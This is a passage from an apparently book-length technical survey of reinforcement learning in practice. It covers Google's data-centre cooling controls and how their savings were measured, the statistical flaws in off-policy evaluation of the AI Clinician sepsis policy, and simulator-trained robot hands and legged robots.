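Another Google patent application, which dates back to April 2017, shows how the local checks could work. In Gao, Gamble and colleagues (2022), *Integrating Machine Learning into Control Systems for Industrial Facilities*, the local controller compares each proposed setting with a permitted range. For example, if at most ten cooling towers may run, it rejects a proposal to start an eleventh. It can also reject settings that change too fast or fluctuate too much, a sign that the predictions have become unstable, and it can refuse to act when a sensor reading is outside its normal range. A regular "heartbeat" signal confirms that the cloud software is still connected.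 If the signal stops for too long, ordinary rules take over. When a proposal fails a safety check, the controller can keep the last known good settings while it switches to those rules.

Uncertainty estimation depends on the networks' predictions differing when they are wrong, but networks trained on similar records can make the same mistake. Fixed limits apply whatever the networks predict, as they did for BCOOLER, but they can allow a bad combination of individually permitted settings, which monitoring and operators must help catch. An inefficient combination that stays within every temperature and pressure limit usually does no more than waste electricity.

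Google also gave up some possible savings for safety. Gamble and Gao write that they confined the software to a narrower operating range and planned to widen it as the technology matured. Google thus staged the rollout, first from advice to control and then from narrow limits to wider ones.

### What the percentages measure

Direct control saved about 12 per cent at first and about 30 per cent after nine months. The 2016 figure was 40 per cent, but the published details do not show that automatic control was less effective or that the tighter limits caused the ten-point difference.

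| | 2016 recommendations | 2018 direct control |
|---|---|---|
| Saving | 40% of cooling energy, or 15% of PUE overhead | 12% at launch, about 30% nine months later |
| Measure | Total energy used for cooling | Energy used per ton of cooling |
| Baseline | Apparently the same plant with recommendations off | Historical performance before AI control |
| Sites | One, unnamed | Several, unnamed |
| Period | Graph of one "typical day"; length of test not given | Graph from September 2017 to July 2018 |
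| Uncertainty | None given | Shaded band, not explained |

A ton of cooling is a rate of heat removal, about 3.5 kilowatts. Energy per ton is a fairer measure than total cooling energy when the server load changes, because a plant with half the heat to remove will use less energy even without any improvement. But weather affects both measures. Cooling towers work better in cool, dry air, and one operator, Dan Fuenffinger, praised the software for using winter conditions to make colder water. A comparison with past performance needs to match the weather, as Gao had done in 2014, but Gamble and Gao do not say whether or how they did this.

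The historical baseline is also ambiguous, because "before AI control" could mean before the 2016 recommendations or only before the software took direct control. If the baseline includes months when operators were already following the recommendations, the 30 per cent saving came on top of earlier savings. A plant that cut its energy use by 40 per cent and then cut the remainder by 30 per cent would have saved 58 per cent in all. If the baseline comes entirely from before 2016, the 30 per cent already includes whatever the recommendations had achieved.

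The rise from 12 to 30 per cent is also hard to interpret. Gamble and Gao attribute it to learning, and their graph plots the saving beside the number of training examples, which grew from about 12 million to more than 80 million. Both lines rise steadily, but almost any two quantities that grow with time would show the same pattern. They also do not define a training example. One plant sampled every five minutes produces only about 105,000 snapshots a year, so they must have counted something else or combined a great deal of data.

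More importantly, the graph shows a trailing twelve-month figure, which can rise even when the software does not improve. Suppose a program saves 36 per cent every month from the start, in a plant whose energy use is otherwise constant. The trailing average would show a saving of 3 per cent after one month, 12 per cent after four and 30 per cent after ten, because months under the program would replace months without it. Google may have calculated its line differently, for instance by averaging only the months under AI control. Changes in the weather, the limits or the mix of sites could also have contributed to the rise. The software probably did improve with more data, but the graph cannot show by how much.

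The savings are hard to dismiss, because Google had precise meters and a large effect appeared and disappeared as operators switched the recommendations on and off. But an outsider cannot tell how much of either percentage would remain in a matched comparison over a full year. Evans and Gao had promised a publication explaining the method so that other operators could benefit. The 2018 announcement describes the safeguards in more detail but omits the site-by-site results needed to check the savings.

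### Three hours of exploration on the server floor

A different Google team published a smaller experiment in much more detail. In *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, Lazic, Lu and colleagues (2018) controlled the air on one large server floor, whereas DeepMind had worked on the plant that supplies the chilled water. Dozens of air-handling units drew in hot air from behind the servers, cooled it with chilled water and blew it back to the front. The software set each unit's fan speed and water-valve opening. It had to keep the air temperature near its target and maintain a pressure difference that drew cool air through the servers.

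The existing system had a separate PID controller for each unit. These worked independently, so some units could run at full capacity while others did little, and another layer of software had to rebalance them. Lazic and colleagues wanted to choose all the settings together, which required a model of how each unit affected the temperatures and pressures around it.

The software learned this model by making small random changes for about three hours. Every 30 seconds, it moved each fan speed and valve opening up or down by a random amount, up to a set limit, while keeping each within a range that past operation suggested was safe. The model was linear, so it predicted each new reading as a weighted sum of recent readings and settings. The team simplified it further by assuming that each place on the floor depended only on nearby units, and that similar parts of the floor behaved alike.

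Lazic and colleagues had plenty of historical data, but it was less useful than the exploration data. The old controllers kept the cooled air at a fixed number of degrees above the incoming water, so a model could predict the air temperature from the water temperature without learning what the fans and valves did. BCOOLER's developers later had the same problem with their old rules. To test the difference, Lazic and colleagues trained one model on three hours of exploration data and another on a week of historical data, 56 times as much. Each model then ran the floor for about a day. In periods when temperature and pressure were close to their targets, the controller using the exploration model had a lower cost score, 110 against 118.

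A third model, trained on data from a controller that always chose the action that currently looked best, did worse still, at 140. Warmer incoming water that day could have caused some of that gap. The conference's referees, in NIPS's *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (2018), noted the difference and asked how hard it would be to equalise the water temperature. When the team divided its results by water temperature and server load, the exploration model still had the lowest score in all four groups.

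The team compared the new controller with the old ones by giving them the same kind of temperature target. The new controller ran for one day and the old ones for a week. The analysis again used only readings close to the targets, about 74 per cent of the data for each. The average cost score was 117 for the new controller and 142 for the old ones. The old controllers did better when the incoming water was cool and the server load light, scoring 95 to the new controller's 106, but they scored 188 to its 129 when the water was warmer and the load heavy.

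These scores use the squares of the fan and valve settings as a convenient approximation to the cost of power and water. In dollars, cooling with the new controller cost 6 per cent less than with the old ones. A second version, which directly controlled the temperature in front of the servers, saved 9.3 per cent. The team's headline estimate of about 9 per cent therefore reflects both better coordination and a change in what the controller regulated.

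*Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) reports the result as a 17.9 per cent cost reduction, which is the fall in the score from 142 to 117. It also says that Lazic and colleagues criticised the 40 per cent claim for lacking peer review and reproducibility. Lazic and colleagues' paper contains no such criticism, and cites DeepMind's work as showing that machine learning can improve PUE.

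The experiment is easier to judge than Google's larger claims because the team published its comparison, including the conditions in which its controller performed worse. But the comparison covers only one day against one week, on one floor. Lazic and colleagues wrote that a precise estimate would need longer experiments, and that longer operation might require new exploration as conditions changed. The comparison also excludes a quarter of the data, including the periods when a controller was furthest from its targets, which are important for safety. One referee asked whether anyone had monitored critical temperatures during the random exploration. The published paper describes limits on the settings but no automatic stop for high temperatures.

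### Why model-predictive control is a close relative

Model-predictive control, which the first artificial-pancreas trials had also used, plans a sequence of actions from its forecasts, typically carries out only the first, and then plans again with new readings. Lazic and colleagues had their controller replan every 30 seconds, so an error in one forecast could affect only a short period before the controller corrected it.

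Reinforcement learning usually learns either a policy or an estimate of the return from each action. Google's plant software learned such an estimate, since its networks predicted future efficiency directly from a state and a candidate action. Model-predictive control does not require learning, and many engineers write the model from physics and leave it unchanged. Lazic and colleagues called their work model-based reinforcement learning because their software learned its model by acting on the real data-centre floor.

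The distinction between reinforcement learning and model-predictive control matters when developers claim that one is more practical than the other. Luo and colleagues give as an advantage of reinforcement learning that, unlike model-predictive control, it needs no detailed physical model of each building. But the server-floor controller, which used model-predictive control, did not need one either. It used a linear model and three hours of data, whereas engineers typically spent weeks configuring and testing a new floor. These experiments do not show which method saves more, because the two controllers ran different equipment and, as a referee complained, Lazic and colleagues did not compare theirs with DeepMind's.

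### The case for learning on a live plant

Google had good reason to think it could let software learn on working data centres before proving the savings. The software could replace a poor water-temperature setting five minutes later, and most poor settings would only waste some electricity. The operators had set tight limits, watched the plant constantly and could take back control at any time. The fallback was the kind of rule-based control that already ran such plants. Google also owned the buildings and would pay for any damage, so it mainly needed to convince its own operators and engineers.

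Google's data-centre cooling plants were also relatively easy to control. Luo and colleagues note that cooling demand in a Google data centre tends to be stable, while demand in a commercial building changes with the number of people inside. BCOOLER also had to control several chillers together, so it had far more possible actions and constraints than the earlier system.

Under these conditions, Google needed to know that a person or a system would catch a dangerous action in time, but not that each action would save energy. This standard was much easier to meet, and it made live learning a reasonable alternative to building an accurate simulator. Meta's *simulator based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) started with a simulator instead.

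But the standard depends on the safeguards working, and reversing a setting may not prevent damage. Servers can overheat before the plant recovers, and frequent large changes can wear out fans and valves. The advisory period was only a partial test, because operators vetted the recommendations before carrying them out. Google published no count of rejected actions, automatic failovers or operator overrides from the first year. Those counts would have helped other plant owners more than another percentage saving, because they would have shown how often safeguards or operators had to intervene.

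## 2018 to 2019: a sepsis treatment policy scored on past patients

Google's software could learn on a working cooling plant, but researchers could not experiment this way on intensive care patients. They instead used old hospital records to develop a policy for treating sepsis, then used other old records to estimate how patients would have fared if doctors had followed it. In October 2018, a team led from Imperial College London published the best-known of these policies, the AI Clinician, and reported that its estimated value was reliably higher than that of the doctors' own treatment. Other researchers soon argued that the records could not support this claim.

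In sepsis, the body's response to an infection makes blood vessels widen and leak, so blood pressure falls and the organs receive too little oxygen. Doctors treat the infection with antibiotics and support the blood pressure with intravenous fluid, which refills the vessels, and vasopressors, which narrow them. Excess fluid collects in the tissues and can damage organs, and too much vasopressor can also do lasting harm. Doctors disagree about how much fluid to give and when to start a vasopressor. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study of how clinicians respond to computer recommendations, notes that these choices clearly matter on average, but that their effect on an individual patient is largely unknowable.

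### From records to a policy

In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) developed the policy on 17,083 admissions of patients with sepsis from MIMIC-III, a public database from a Boston teaching hospital. They tested the finished policy on 79,073 admissions to 128 other American intensive-care units, from a database belonging to the device manufacturer Philips. Each record covered up to 72 hours around the start of sepsis, in four-hour steps, with 48 variables such as age, heart rate, laboratory results and the drugs given.

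No two patients have identical readings, so the team grouped the four-hour summaries using *k-means clustering*, which sorts data points into a chosen number of groups of similar points. Each of the 750 groups was a state, and the team added two more states for discharge and death. An action combined one of five levels of total fluid with one of five levels of the highest vasopressor dose in the four hours, which made 25 possible actions. For each drug, one level meant none, and the other four each covered a quarter of the nonzero doses doctors had given, ranked by size.

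The team then estimated the probability of each move between states by counting past cases. If 40 patients in one state received a certain combination and 10 of them moved to a second state, the estimated probability of that move was one in four. The team left out moves that occurred fewer than five times, so that the policy could not recommend treatments doctors had hardly ever tried. The reward was 100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not, and each step of delay reduced its value by 1 per cent.

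The team used this table of probabilities to calculate the best action in every state by *policy iteration*. The program starts with a random policy, works out the expected return from each state, switches each state to the action with the highest expected return, and repeats until the policy stops changing. The final policy depends on how the clustering happened to group the patients, so they built 500 models, each from a different random 80 per cent of the Boston data, and scored them on the remaining 20 per cent. They calculated a lower bound that each policy's true return should exceed with 95 per cent confidence, and kept the policy with the highest bound.

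On the Philips data, the doctors' treatment had a median estimated value of 56.9, compared with 84.5 for the policy. On average, the policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave. Doctors gave a vasopressor 17 per cent of the time, while the policy recommended one 30 per cent of the time. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doses were close to the recommended ones, and rose as the difference grew.

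### Reweighting the patients

The estimated values came from a form of *importance sampling*, the usual way of reweighting past cases in off-policy evaluation. Let a history H be the sequence of states and actions in one patient's stay, with return R(H). The new policy π would produce that history with probability p_π(H), and the behaviour policy b produced it with probability p_b(H). The average return under the new policy is

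Σ p_π(H) × R(H) = Σ p_b(H) × [p_π(H) ÷ p_b(H)] × R(H)

where the sum runs over all possible histories. The right-hand side is an average over histories produced by the behaviour policy, which are the ones in the records, with each return multiplied by the ratio in brackets.

Each history's probability is a product. It contains the probability of the first state and then, for every step, the probability that the policy chooses the action and the probability that the patient moves to the next state. A patient's body responds to a dose in the same way whoever chose it, so the first state and the moves between states have the same probabilities under both policies and cancel. Only the choices remain, and the weight for one patient is

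w = [π(a₁|s₁) ÷ b(a₁|s₁)] × [π(a₂|s₂) ÷ b(a₂|s₂)] × … 

where π(a|s) is the probability that the new policy chooses action a in state s, and b(a|s) is the same for the doctors. The basic estimate is the sum of w × R over all patients, divided by the number of patients. Researchers estimate b from how often doctors chose each action in each state.

If the new policy always chooses one fixed action in each state, π(a|s) is either 1 or 0, and a patient's whole weight becomes zero if the doctor departs from the policy even once. Suppose doctors choose the policy's action 30 per cent of the time and a patient's stay involves ten independent decisions. The chance that the doctor and the policy agree on all ten is 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million. Among 17,000 patients, the expected number of such matches is about 0.1.

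The 30 per cent figure is not too low. In the Philips data, doctors gave close to the recommended dose of fluid 36 per cent of the time and of vasopressor 58 per cent of the time, so they cannot have matched both more than 36 per cent of the time. But real decisions are not independent, since a doctor who gives no vasopressor at noon will usually give none at four o'clock, and some patients stay for only a few steps. That is why Gottesman and colleagues found as many as 25 matching patients among 3,855 when they tested their own policy on the Boston data.

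If one of the 17,000 patients in the example matches and survives, that patient's weight is 1 ÷ 0.3¹⁰, or about 169,000. The basic estimate is then 169,000 × 100 ÷ 17,000, which is nearly 1,000 on a scale with a maximum of 100. If no patient matches, the estimate is zero. Gottesman and colleagues also got basic estimates that were many orders of magnitude too large when they used real data.

*Weighted importance sampling*, which the AI Clinician's developers used, divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients:

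estimated value = Σ(w × R) ÷ Σw

This keeps the estimate within the possible range. In the example it gives exactly 100, because the only patient who counts survived. The estimate now looks reasonable but contains no more information than before. It approaches the true value as the number of patients grows, if the other assumptions hold, but it can be badly biased in a small sample. Gottesman and colleagues therefore treat wild results from the basic version as a warning against relying on the weighted one.

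The effective sample size measures how serious the problem is:

effective sample size = (Σw)² ÷ Σw²

If 25 patients match and all have the same weight, the effective sample size is 25. If one has a weight of 100 and the other 24 each have a weight of 1, it is 124² ÷ (100² + 24), or about 1.5. The figure of 25 from the Boston data was a count of patients with non-zero weights, so by this formula the effective sample size was at most 25.

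### The AI Clinician's score

To avoid zero weights, Komorowski and colleagues softened the policy for the test, so that it took the recommended action 99 per cent of the time and some other action 1 per cent of the time. But if the 1 per cent is shared equally among the 24 other combinations, the recommended action is still about 2,400 times as likely as any other. The patients whose treatment disagreed least often with the policy therefore still dominate the average. The paper's main text and methods do not report an effective sample size, so readers cannot tell how many patients the 84.5 depends on.

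*Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019), the developers' reply to critics, reports that in 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended action more than 5 per cent of the time. The developers offer this as evidence that the policy does not recommend treatments almost nobody has tried, and it partly answers that concern. But it makes the statistical problem look worse. The 5 per cent threshold is only slightly above the 4 per cent expected if doctors had picked among the 25 combinations at random, and in the other 237 states they had chosen the recommended action 5 per cent of the time or less. At 5 per cent agreement, only one patient in 400 would have been treated as the policy recommends for two decisions in a row.

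Converting the scores into death rates gives another check. Gottesman and colleagues use the approximation

value ≈ γᵀ × 100 × (1 − 2m)

where m is the share of patients who die, T is the average number of steps and γ is the discount per step. For the AI Clinician γ was 0.99, and the Boston records averaged about 14 steps. With those figures, the doctors' 56.9 corresponds to a death rate of about 17 per cent, close to the 16.4 per cent who died in hospital in the Philips data. The policy's 84.5 corresponds to between 1 and 2 per cent. Even with no discount at all, it would mean about 8 per cent, or half the actual deaths.

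It is very hard to believe that adjusting two existing treatments could produce such a large improvement, especially as the paper notes that attempts to develop new treatments for sepsis had failed for 10 to 15 years. It seems more likely that the patients who received most of the weight in the estimate were less ill than the rest.

Choosing the policy with the highest of 500 uncertain scores may have added to the optimism, because the top score is likely to reflect luck as well as the quality of the policy. The team then tested the chosen policy on the Philips data, which came from patients at other hospitals. This is a fair safeguard against that kind of luck, but not against a bias that affects both databases.

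The developers also kept the policy fixed and re-estimated the doctors' behaviour with 500 different groupings of patients. The policy's lower bound exceeded the doctors' upper bound in 66.4 per cent of these tests, and the result was no longer clear in the remaining third or so. Komorowski and colleagues explain that their selection method would have discarded the models with low scores. The variation is still a reason for concern, because a real difference between two ways of treating patients should not depend so much on how a program groups them.

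Gottesman and colleagues recommend evaluating policies that allow several actions in each state and stay close to what doctors already do. If the allowed actions covered 60 per cent of doctors' choices instead of 30, the treatment of about 100 of 17,000 patients would match the policy at all ten decisions, instead of 0.1. *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019) therefore concludes that records are better for refining existing practice than for discovering new treatments. However, a policy close to existing practice has less room to improve on it.

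### The policy that treated nobody

In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) at Emory University criticized how the 2018 paper evaluated its policies. They pointed to a graph in the paper showing that, for most of the 500 models, giving no patients any fluid or vasopressor scored higher than the doctors' treatment. They argued that an evaluation method that scores no treatment above the doctors' treatment for patients with sepsis must be flawed.

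Jeter and colleagues blamed the weighting. When a very ill patient dies despite good treatment, the death counts against the doctors. If the policy would have recommended a different treatment, the death hardly counts against the policy. A policy can therefore score well by recommending different treatments from the doctors' in the hardest cases. Jeter and colleagues wrongly described this weighting as part of the training, which used policy iteration. But the developers used the weighted scores to choose among their 500 models, so the same bias could have influenced which policy they kept.

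Komorowski and colleagues replied that the no-treatment score was meaningless because it came only from patients who had received neither drug, and these were the healthiest. They argued that the AI Clinician could not have benefited from the same bias. If the bias towards healthy patients were strong, the policy would mostly have recommended no treatment, but it recommended vasopressors more often than doctors gave them.

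The developers explain the no-treatment score correctly, but in doing so they concede that the method can rank a dangerous policy above real doctors. The second part of their reply is weaker. A policy can recommend plenty of drugs overall and still get most of its weight from patients with mild illness, because those are the patients for whom its recommendations match the doctors' decisions for an entire stay. The developers could have settled the matter by comparing the illness scores of the heavily weighted patients with those of everyone else, but their reply doesn't include this comparison.

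Jeter and colleagues also trained their own version on 5,366 Boston patients who had all received both drugs. It scored well, yet for one patient it recommended no treatment during several hours of dangerously low blood pressure. The AI Clinician's developers objected that this was a different model, trained on different patients, and that the example was a single unusual case. They were right that the case is not evidence of what the AI Clinician would recommend. At most, it shows that a similar method can give a high score to a policy that makes at least one alarming recommendation.

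The critics also argued that two-thirds of the patients had never received a vasopressor and so had no need of the AI Clinician. The reply answers this convincingly. When to start a drug is one of the hardest decisions in intensive care, and a policy trained only on patients who received the drug could not learn when to withhold it. Some of the patients who never received a vasopressor may also have needed one.

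### Reasons that never reached the records

Even with millions of matching patients, importance sampling gives the right answer only if the recorded state includes everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. Otherwise a difference between two groups of patients looks like an effect of their treatment, a problem called *confounding*.

Suppose 100 patients are in the same recorded state, but a doctor at the bedside can see that 50 of them are deteriorating. Doctors give a high dose of vasopressor to 40 of the deteriorating patients and 10 of the others, and a low dose to the rest. Suppose the dose makes no difference, and 40 per cent of the deteriorating patients and 10 per cent of the others die whatever they receive. There are then 17 deaths among the 50 patients on the high dose and 8 among the 50 on the low dose, so the high dose appears to double the risk of death. Importance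 sampling cannot correct this, because it uses the doctors' probabilities of choosing each dose given the recorded state, which is the same for all 100 patients.

In this example confounding makes a drug look harmful, and the same effect could explain why the policy recommended less fluid than doctors gave. Confounding can also make a drug look beneficial, which could explain why the policy recommended more vasopressor. Doctors sometimes withhold a vasopressor from a dying patient because they judge further treatment futile, and the records then link death with the absence of the drug.

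Komorowski and colleagues recognised part of this problem and excluded patients whose treatment had been withdrawn. They identified these as patients who had received a vasopressor, had stopped receiving it by the end of the recorded period, and had died within the next 24 hours. This rule would miss patients whose doctors decided never to start a vasopressor. The number of such patients left in the data is unknown.

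The database listed laboratory results at the time of the blood sample, so the policy had access to some results before the doctors had seen them. When the developers delayed the results of the slower tests by four hours, the policy's score barely changed, from 84.5 to 85.1. This check covers only timing, and no similar test can reveal what doctors saw but did not write down. In the 2019 reply, the developers accepted the general limits of retrospective research but did not show that the 48 variables were enough.

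Komorowski, Celi and Faisal, three of the AI Clinician's developers, also co-wrote both papers by Gottesman and colleagues, the first of which appeared five months before the AI Clinician. Much of the disagreement was about how confidently to present the result, since these developers had already co-written a detailed account of its weaknesses.

### Coarse states and four-hour steps

A policy can recommend the right dose only if patients in the same state need the same treatment. Gottesman and colleagues tested how much the grouping of patients into states matters. They clustered patients into 100 groups and trained a policy, then repeated the clustering four times from different random starting points and retrained the policy each time. The later policies agreed with the first on about 26 per cent of treatments. With 200 groups, agreement with the first policy fell to 14 per cent. The patients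 and the learning method had not changed, so most of the individual recommendations depended on an arbitrary choice of how to group the patients.

Using more groups makes the patients in each one more alike but leaves less data per group. The AI Clinician's training set had 13,666 patients with an average of about 14 steps each, or nearly 200,000 steps in all. Divided among 750 states and 25 actions, that is an average of about ten examples per combination, though common combinations had far more and rare ones had almost none. The program had to use these examples to estimate the chances of moving to hundreds of other states.

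Jeter and colleagues complained that the developers had published no evidence that these estimated probabilities fitted the data. In reply, the developers used the table to simulate 2.5 million patient stays, choosing actions as the doctors had. The simulated death rate was 22.47 per cent, against 22.5 per cent in the data, and the average stay was 14.51 steps, against 14.42. But a table of counted moves is almost bound to reproduce the average outcome of the patients whose moves went into it. The simulation does not test the harder question of whether the table predicts what would happen under a different policy.

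The four-hour steps cause a separate problem. Vasopressors act almost at once, so within one step a patient's blood pressure can collapse, a doctor can start the drug and the pressure can recover. The summary for that step may show a normal average pressure together with a vasopressor. Jeter and colleagues warned that a program trained on such summaries could learn to give vasopressors to patients with normal blood pressure, and would also miss a rapid decline. The developers agreed that four hours was "quite coarse". They had chosen it as a compromise between the available data and the ability to model sudden changes, and suggested that later versions might use shorter steps.

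Shorter time steps would not necessarily solve the problem. With four times as many decisions, the policy would have four times as many chances to disagree with the doctors, so the effective sample size would probably fall even further.

The critics also wanted the reward to include short-term goals such as restoring blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues had the better argument for leaving these out. Randomised trials of different blood-pressure targets in sepsis had found no difference in survival, and there was evidence that improving short-term readings could worsen eventual survival. The 2019 guidelines also warn that rewarding blood pressure alone could lead to excessive doses of vasopressor.

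### Why the lowest point on the plot can mislead

The paper plotted the death rate against the difference between the dose each patient received and the dose the policy recommended. The death rate was lowest where the difference was near zero and rose on either side. This result is easier to understand than an importance-sampling estimate, and probably more persuasive to doctors.

A bad policy can produce the same shape. Suppose doctors give no vasopressor to mildly ill patients, of whom 5 per cent die, a moderate dose to sicker patients, of whom 20 per cent die, and a high dose to the most severely ill, of whom 50 per cent die. A policy that never recommends the drug differs from the doctors' decisions by exactly the dose they gave, so the death rate rises from 5 to 50 per cent as that difference grows. The plot would seem to support giving nobody the drug, even if the drug saved many of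 the most severely ill.

This example produces only one side of the curve. The other side appears when a policy recommends large doses for the sickest patients. A patient can receive far less than the recommended dose only if the recommended dose was high, so these patients were probably very ill. More of them die whether or not a larger dose would have helped.

Gottesman and colleagues drew the plot for their learned policy, for a policy that never treats and for one that picks doses at random. The three curves were similarly U-shaped, and for vasopressors they were indistinguishable. The choice of dose levels contributed to this. Most recorded doses were small and a few were very large, so the typical doses in all but the top level were almost zero on the scale of the plot, and most recommendations looked much like recommending no treatment.

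The AI Clinician's version had another fault. Its developers averaged the differences over each patient's stay, so too much fluid on one day could cancel out too little on the next. In their reply, they gave the example of a patient who received a litre too much and later a litre too little, and so counted as a perfect match. They published new plots of total absolute differences and said this "gives a different picture". The new plots fix the cancellation but don't remove the effect of illness on dose, so they cannot show that following the policy would save lives.

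The original plots also differed between the two databases. According to Jeter and colleagues, receiving 1.2 litres less fluid than the policy recommended nearly doubled the death rate in the Boston data but made no difference in the Philips data. The developers answered that the Boston test set was small and noisy, and that clinical trials had not settled whether restricting fluid was harmful. Both points are reasonable, but if doctors could give much less fluid than recommended without more patients dying, the Philips plot does little to support the recommended dose.

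Jeter and colleagues also questioned the quality of the Philips data, because the developers had excluded 331 of its 459 intensive-care units for incomplete drug records. The exclusion is defensible, since a missing entry could have been mistaken for a decision to give no drug. Jeter and colleagues said that the paper's patient counts implied an implausibly high sepsis rate of 83.5 per cent, which they blamed on biased exclusions, and that the true rate could not be calculated from the published data. The developers replied that the 83.5 per cent left out more than 900,000 patients with no sign of a suspected infection, and that including them gives a rate of about 10.4 per cent. Even if the choice of hospitals was sound, the patients being compared were not equally ill. Despite these objections, *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022)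 again compared death rates with the difference between recommended and actual doses.

### How strongly the developers stated the result

The 2018 abstract says that the policy's value was "on average reliably higher" than that of human clinicians, and that its recommendations "could improve patient outcomes". The body of the paper adds that the work needs prospective trials with real-time data. Imperial's announcement, written by Wighton, put the possible benefit to patients in its headline, *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*. A trade-press report, *AI Clinician can aid doctors in treating sepsis patients*, went further, stating that the system's decision matched or beat the human doctors' 98 per cent of the time.

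The paper's main text contains no such figure, and records could not directly support one. Showing that a different dose would have been better for a particular patient requires that patient's outcome under both doses, and records contain only the outcome under the dose given. Importance sampling estimates an average over many patients, and even that estimate depends on the assumptions above.

By March 2019 Komorowski and colleagues, who developed the system, were describing it much more cautiously. They called it a proof of concept that was "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses directly to patients, and said it might have learned some incorrect decisions. They correctly pointed out that they had always asked for prospective testing. They had also published the identifiers of the patients they used and, after a delay of some months, their code, which made the work easier for others to check.

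The records available in 2019 gave hospitals reason to study the policy further but not to act on its advice. The next step was to run it in shadow mode, which would at least show how often it recommended something doctors considered unsafe.

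## 2018 to 2026: robots trained in simulation

Robot developers had two advantages over the sepsis researchers. A physics engine, which calculates how solid bodies move and collide, can give a policy years of practice in a few hours, and a trial on the real machine shows within minutes whether the policy works. The helicopter team had already worked this way in 2003. From 2018, researchers did the same with neural networks and with robots that are much harder to simulate because they constantly touch things. Their tests directly measured how well the policy worked on the real robot, but many consisted of only ten trials.

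### Randomising the simulator

*Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues, 2018) describes how OpenAI trained a policy to control a commercial robot hand with five fingers and 24 joints. The hand had to turn a block on its palm to match a target orientation, and then a new target appeared. About twelve times a second, the policy chose how far to move the joints. The reward was the reduction in the angle left to turn, with 5 added for reaching a target and 20 subtracted for dropping the block.

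The team knew that its simulator was inaccurate. It turned the joints directly, while the real hand pulls them with tendons, and it treated soft contacts as rigid. The team used *domain randomisation* rather than trying to correct every error. It trained the policy in many versions of the simulator so that the policy could not depend on the details of any one. If the versions vary widely enough, the real hand should behave like one more of them. At the start of each attempt, the program drew new physical values and kept them until the attempt ended. The block's size varied by up to 5 per cent, friction by up to 30 per cent and the masses by up to half, and gravity varied slightly. The team also added delays, sensor noise and small random pushes.

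The policy had a memory, which let it adjust to the version of the simulator it was in. After five seconds of simulated handling, the researchers could use the contents of this memory to predict whether the block was larger or smaller than average with 80 per cent accuracy. With the extra variety, the policy needed about 100 years of simulated experience, compared with three in an unvaried simulator, although this took only about 50 hours of computing.

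On the real hand, the team counted how many targets, up to 50, the policy reached in a row before it dropped the block or spent 80 seconds on one target. To find out which kinds of randomisation mattered, the team trained five policies and gave each ten trials.

| Training | Median targets in a row on the real hand |
|---|---|
| All randomisation | 13 |
| No sensor noise | 8.5 |
| Fixed physical values | 2 |
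| No delays, random pushes or similar effects | 2 |
| No randomisation | 0 |

This is good evidence that randomisation helped, because the team alternated the policies on the same hand, so wear could not give one an advantage. It is much weaker evidence that the policies were reliable. Over ten trials, the best policy reached between 1 and 50 targets per trial, with 188 successes and nine failures in total, or about one failure in every 22 attempts. In simulation, the same policy's median score was 50, the maximum.

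Varying friction and mass in the simulator could not account for some of the failures, such as a block catching in a screw hole that was missing from the simulator. The hand also broke repeatedly, and repairs often changed how it behaved.

### The Rubik's cube

In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) used the same type of hand for a harder task. Existing software worked out which faces to turn, and the learned policy only had to carry out the moves without dropping the cube. The team replaced manually set randomisation ranges with *automatic domain randomisation*, in which training starts in a single version of the simulator and the program widens the ranges as the policy succeeds.

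For the test, the hand started with a solved cube and had to scramble it, which is as hard as solving it. The scramble took 43 steps: 26 turns of a face and 17 flips of the whole cube. The best policy completed it in two of ten trials and got at least halfway in six. In those trials, sensors built into the cube reported the angle of each face. When cameras supplied the angles instead, the policy got halfway in two trials and never finished.

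Two successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 3 and 56 per cent. Even a policy that rarely fails at any single step can often fail at a long task, because the chance of an error grows with the number of steps. If every step is equally reliable, a policy that finishes 43 steps 20 per cent of the time succeeds at about 96 per cent of individual steps. To finish nine times in ten, it would have to fail at no more than about one step in 400.

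The team tried to disrupt the policy by putting a rubber glove on the hand, tying fingers together and poking the cube with a toy giraffe. The hand still managed several turns and flips each time. But the team did not measure success rates under these conditions, so the demonstrations do not show how often the policy would cope with such disturbances.

Akkaya and colleagues ran the 2018 block policy again, unchanged, on their current equipment. The median number of targets it reached fell from 13 to 2. They think that changes to the hand and the simulator caused the drop. They had added rubber to the fingertips and altered the tendons to make the hand last longer. A maintenance team might make similar changes without considering the software. A test result therefore applies to a particular policy on a particular machine, and may not hold after the machine is overhauled.

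Researchers still use automatic domain randomisation, and turning a cube in a robot hand remains a standard problem. *EigenDEXplore* (2026) uses the cube task as a simulated benchmark with a different hand, and the best method averages 12.3 successes in a row.

### Walking robots and measured motors

Besides using randomisation, developers can prepare a policy for reality by measuring the parts of the robot that they cannot model. Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, did both for ANYmal, a four-legged robot the size of a medium dog whose motors drive its joints through springs. Physics equations describe its rigid limbs well, but it is very hard to write equations for the delays and friction between a command and the resulting force.

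The team at ETH Zurich therefore trained a small neural network to predict the force at a joint from its recent movements and its distance from the commanded position. They moved the robot's feet up and down at different speeds, pushed the robot by hand and recorded the results. Less than four minutes of recording gave them over a million examples, because the robot has twelve identical joints and took 400 readings a second from each. They added this network to the simulator and trained the walking policy there, while varying the robot's masses by up to 15 per cent.

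The measurements were essential, because policies trained with two other motor models, one idealised and one the team had tuned by hand for over a week, fell before completing a single step. The network's average error was 0.74 newton-metres on held-out data, but 0.97 on movements made by the finished walking policy, which moved the joints in ways the recordings did not cover. A chiller policy can similarly push a building into unfamiliar conditions, but the motor network's error stayed small enough to tolerate.

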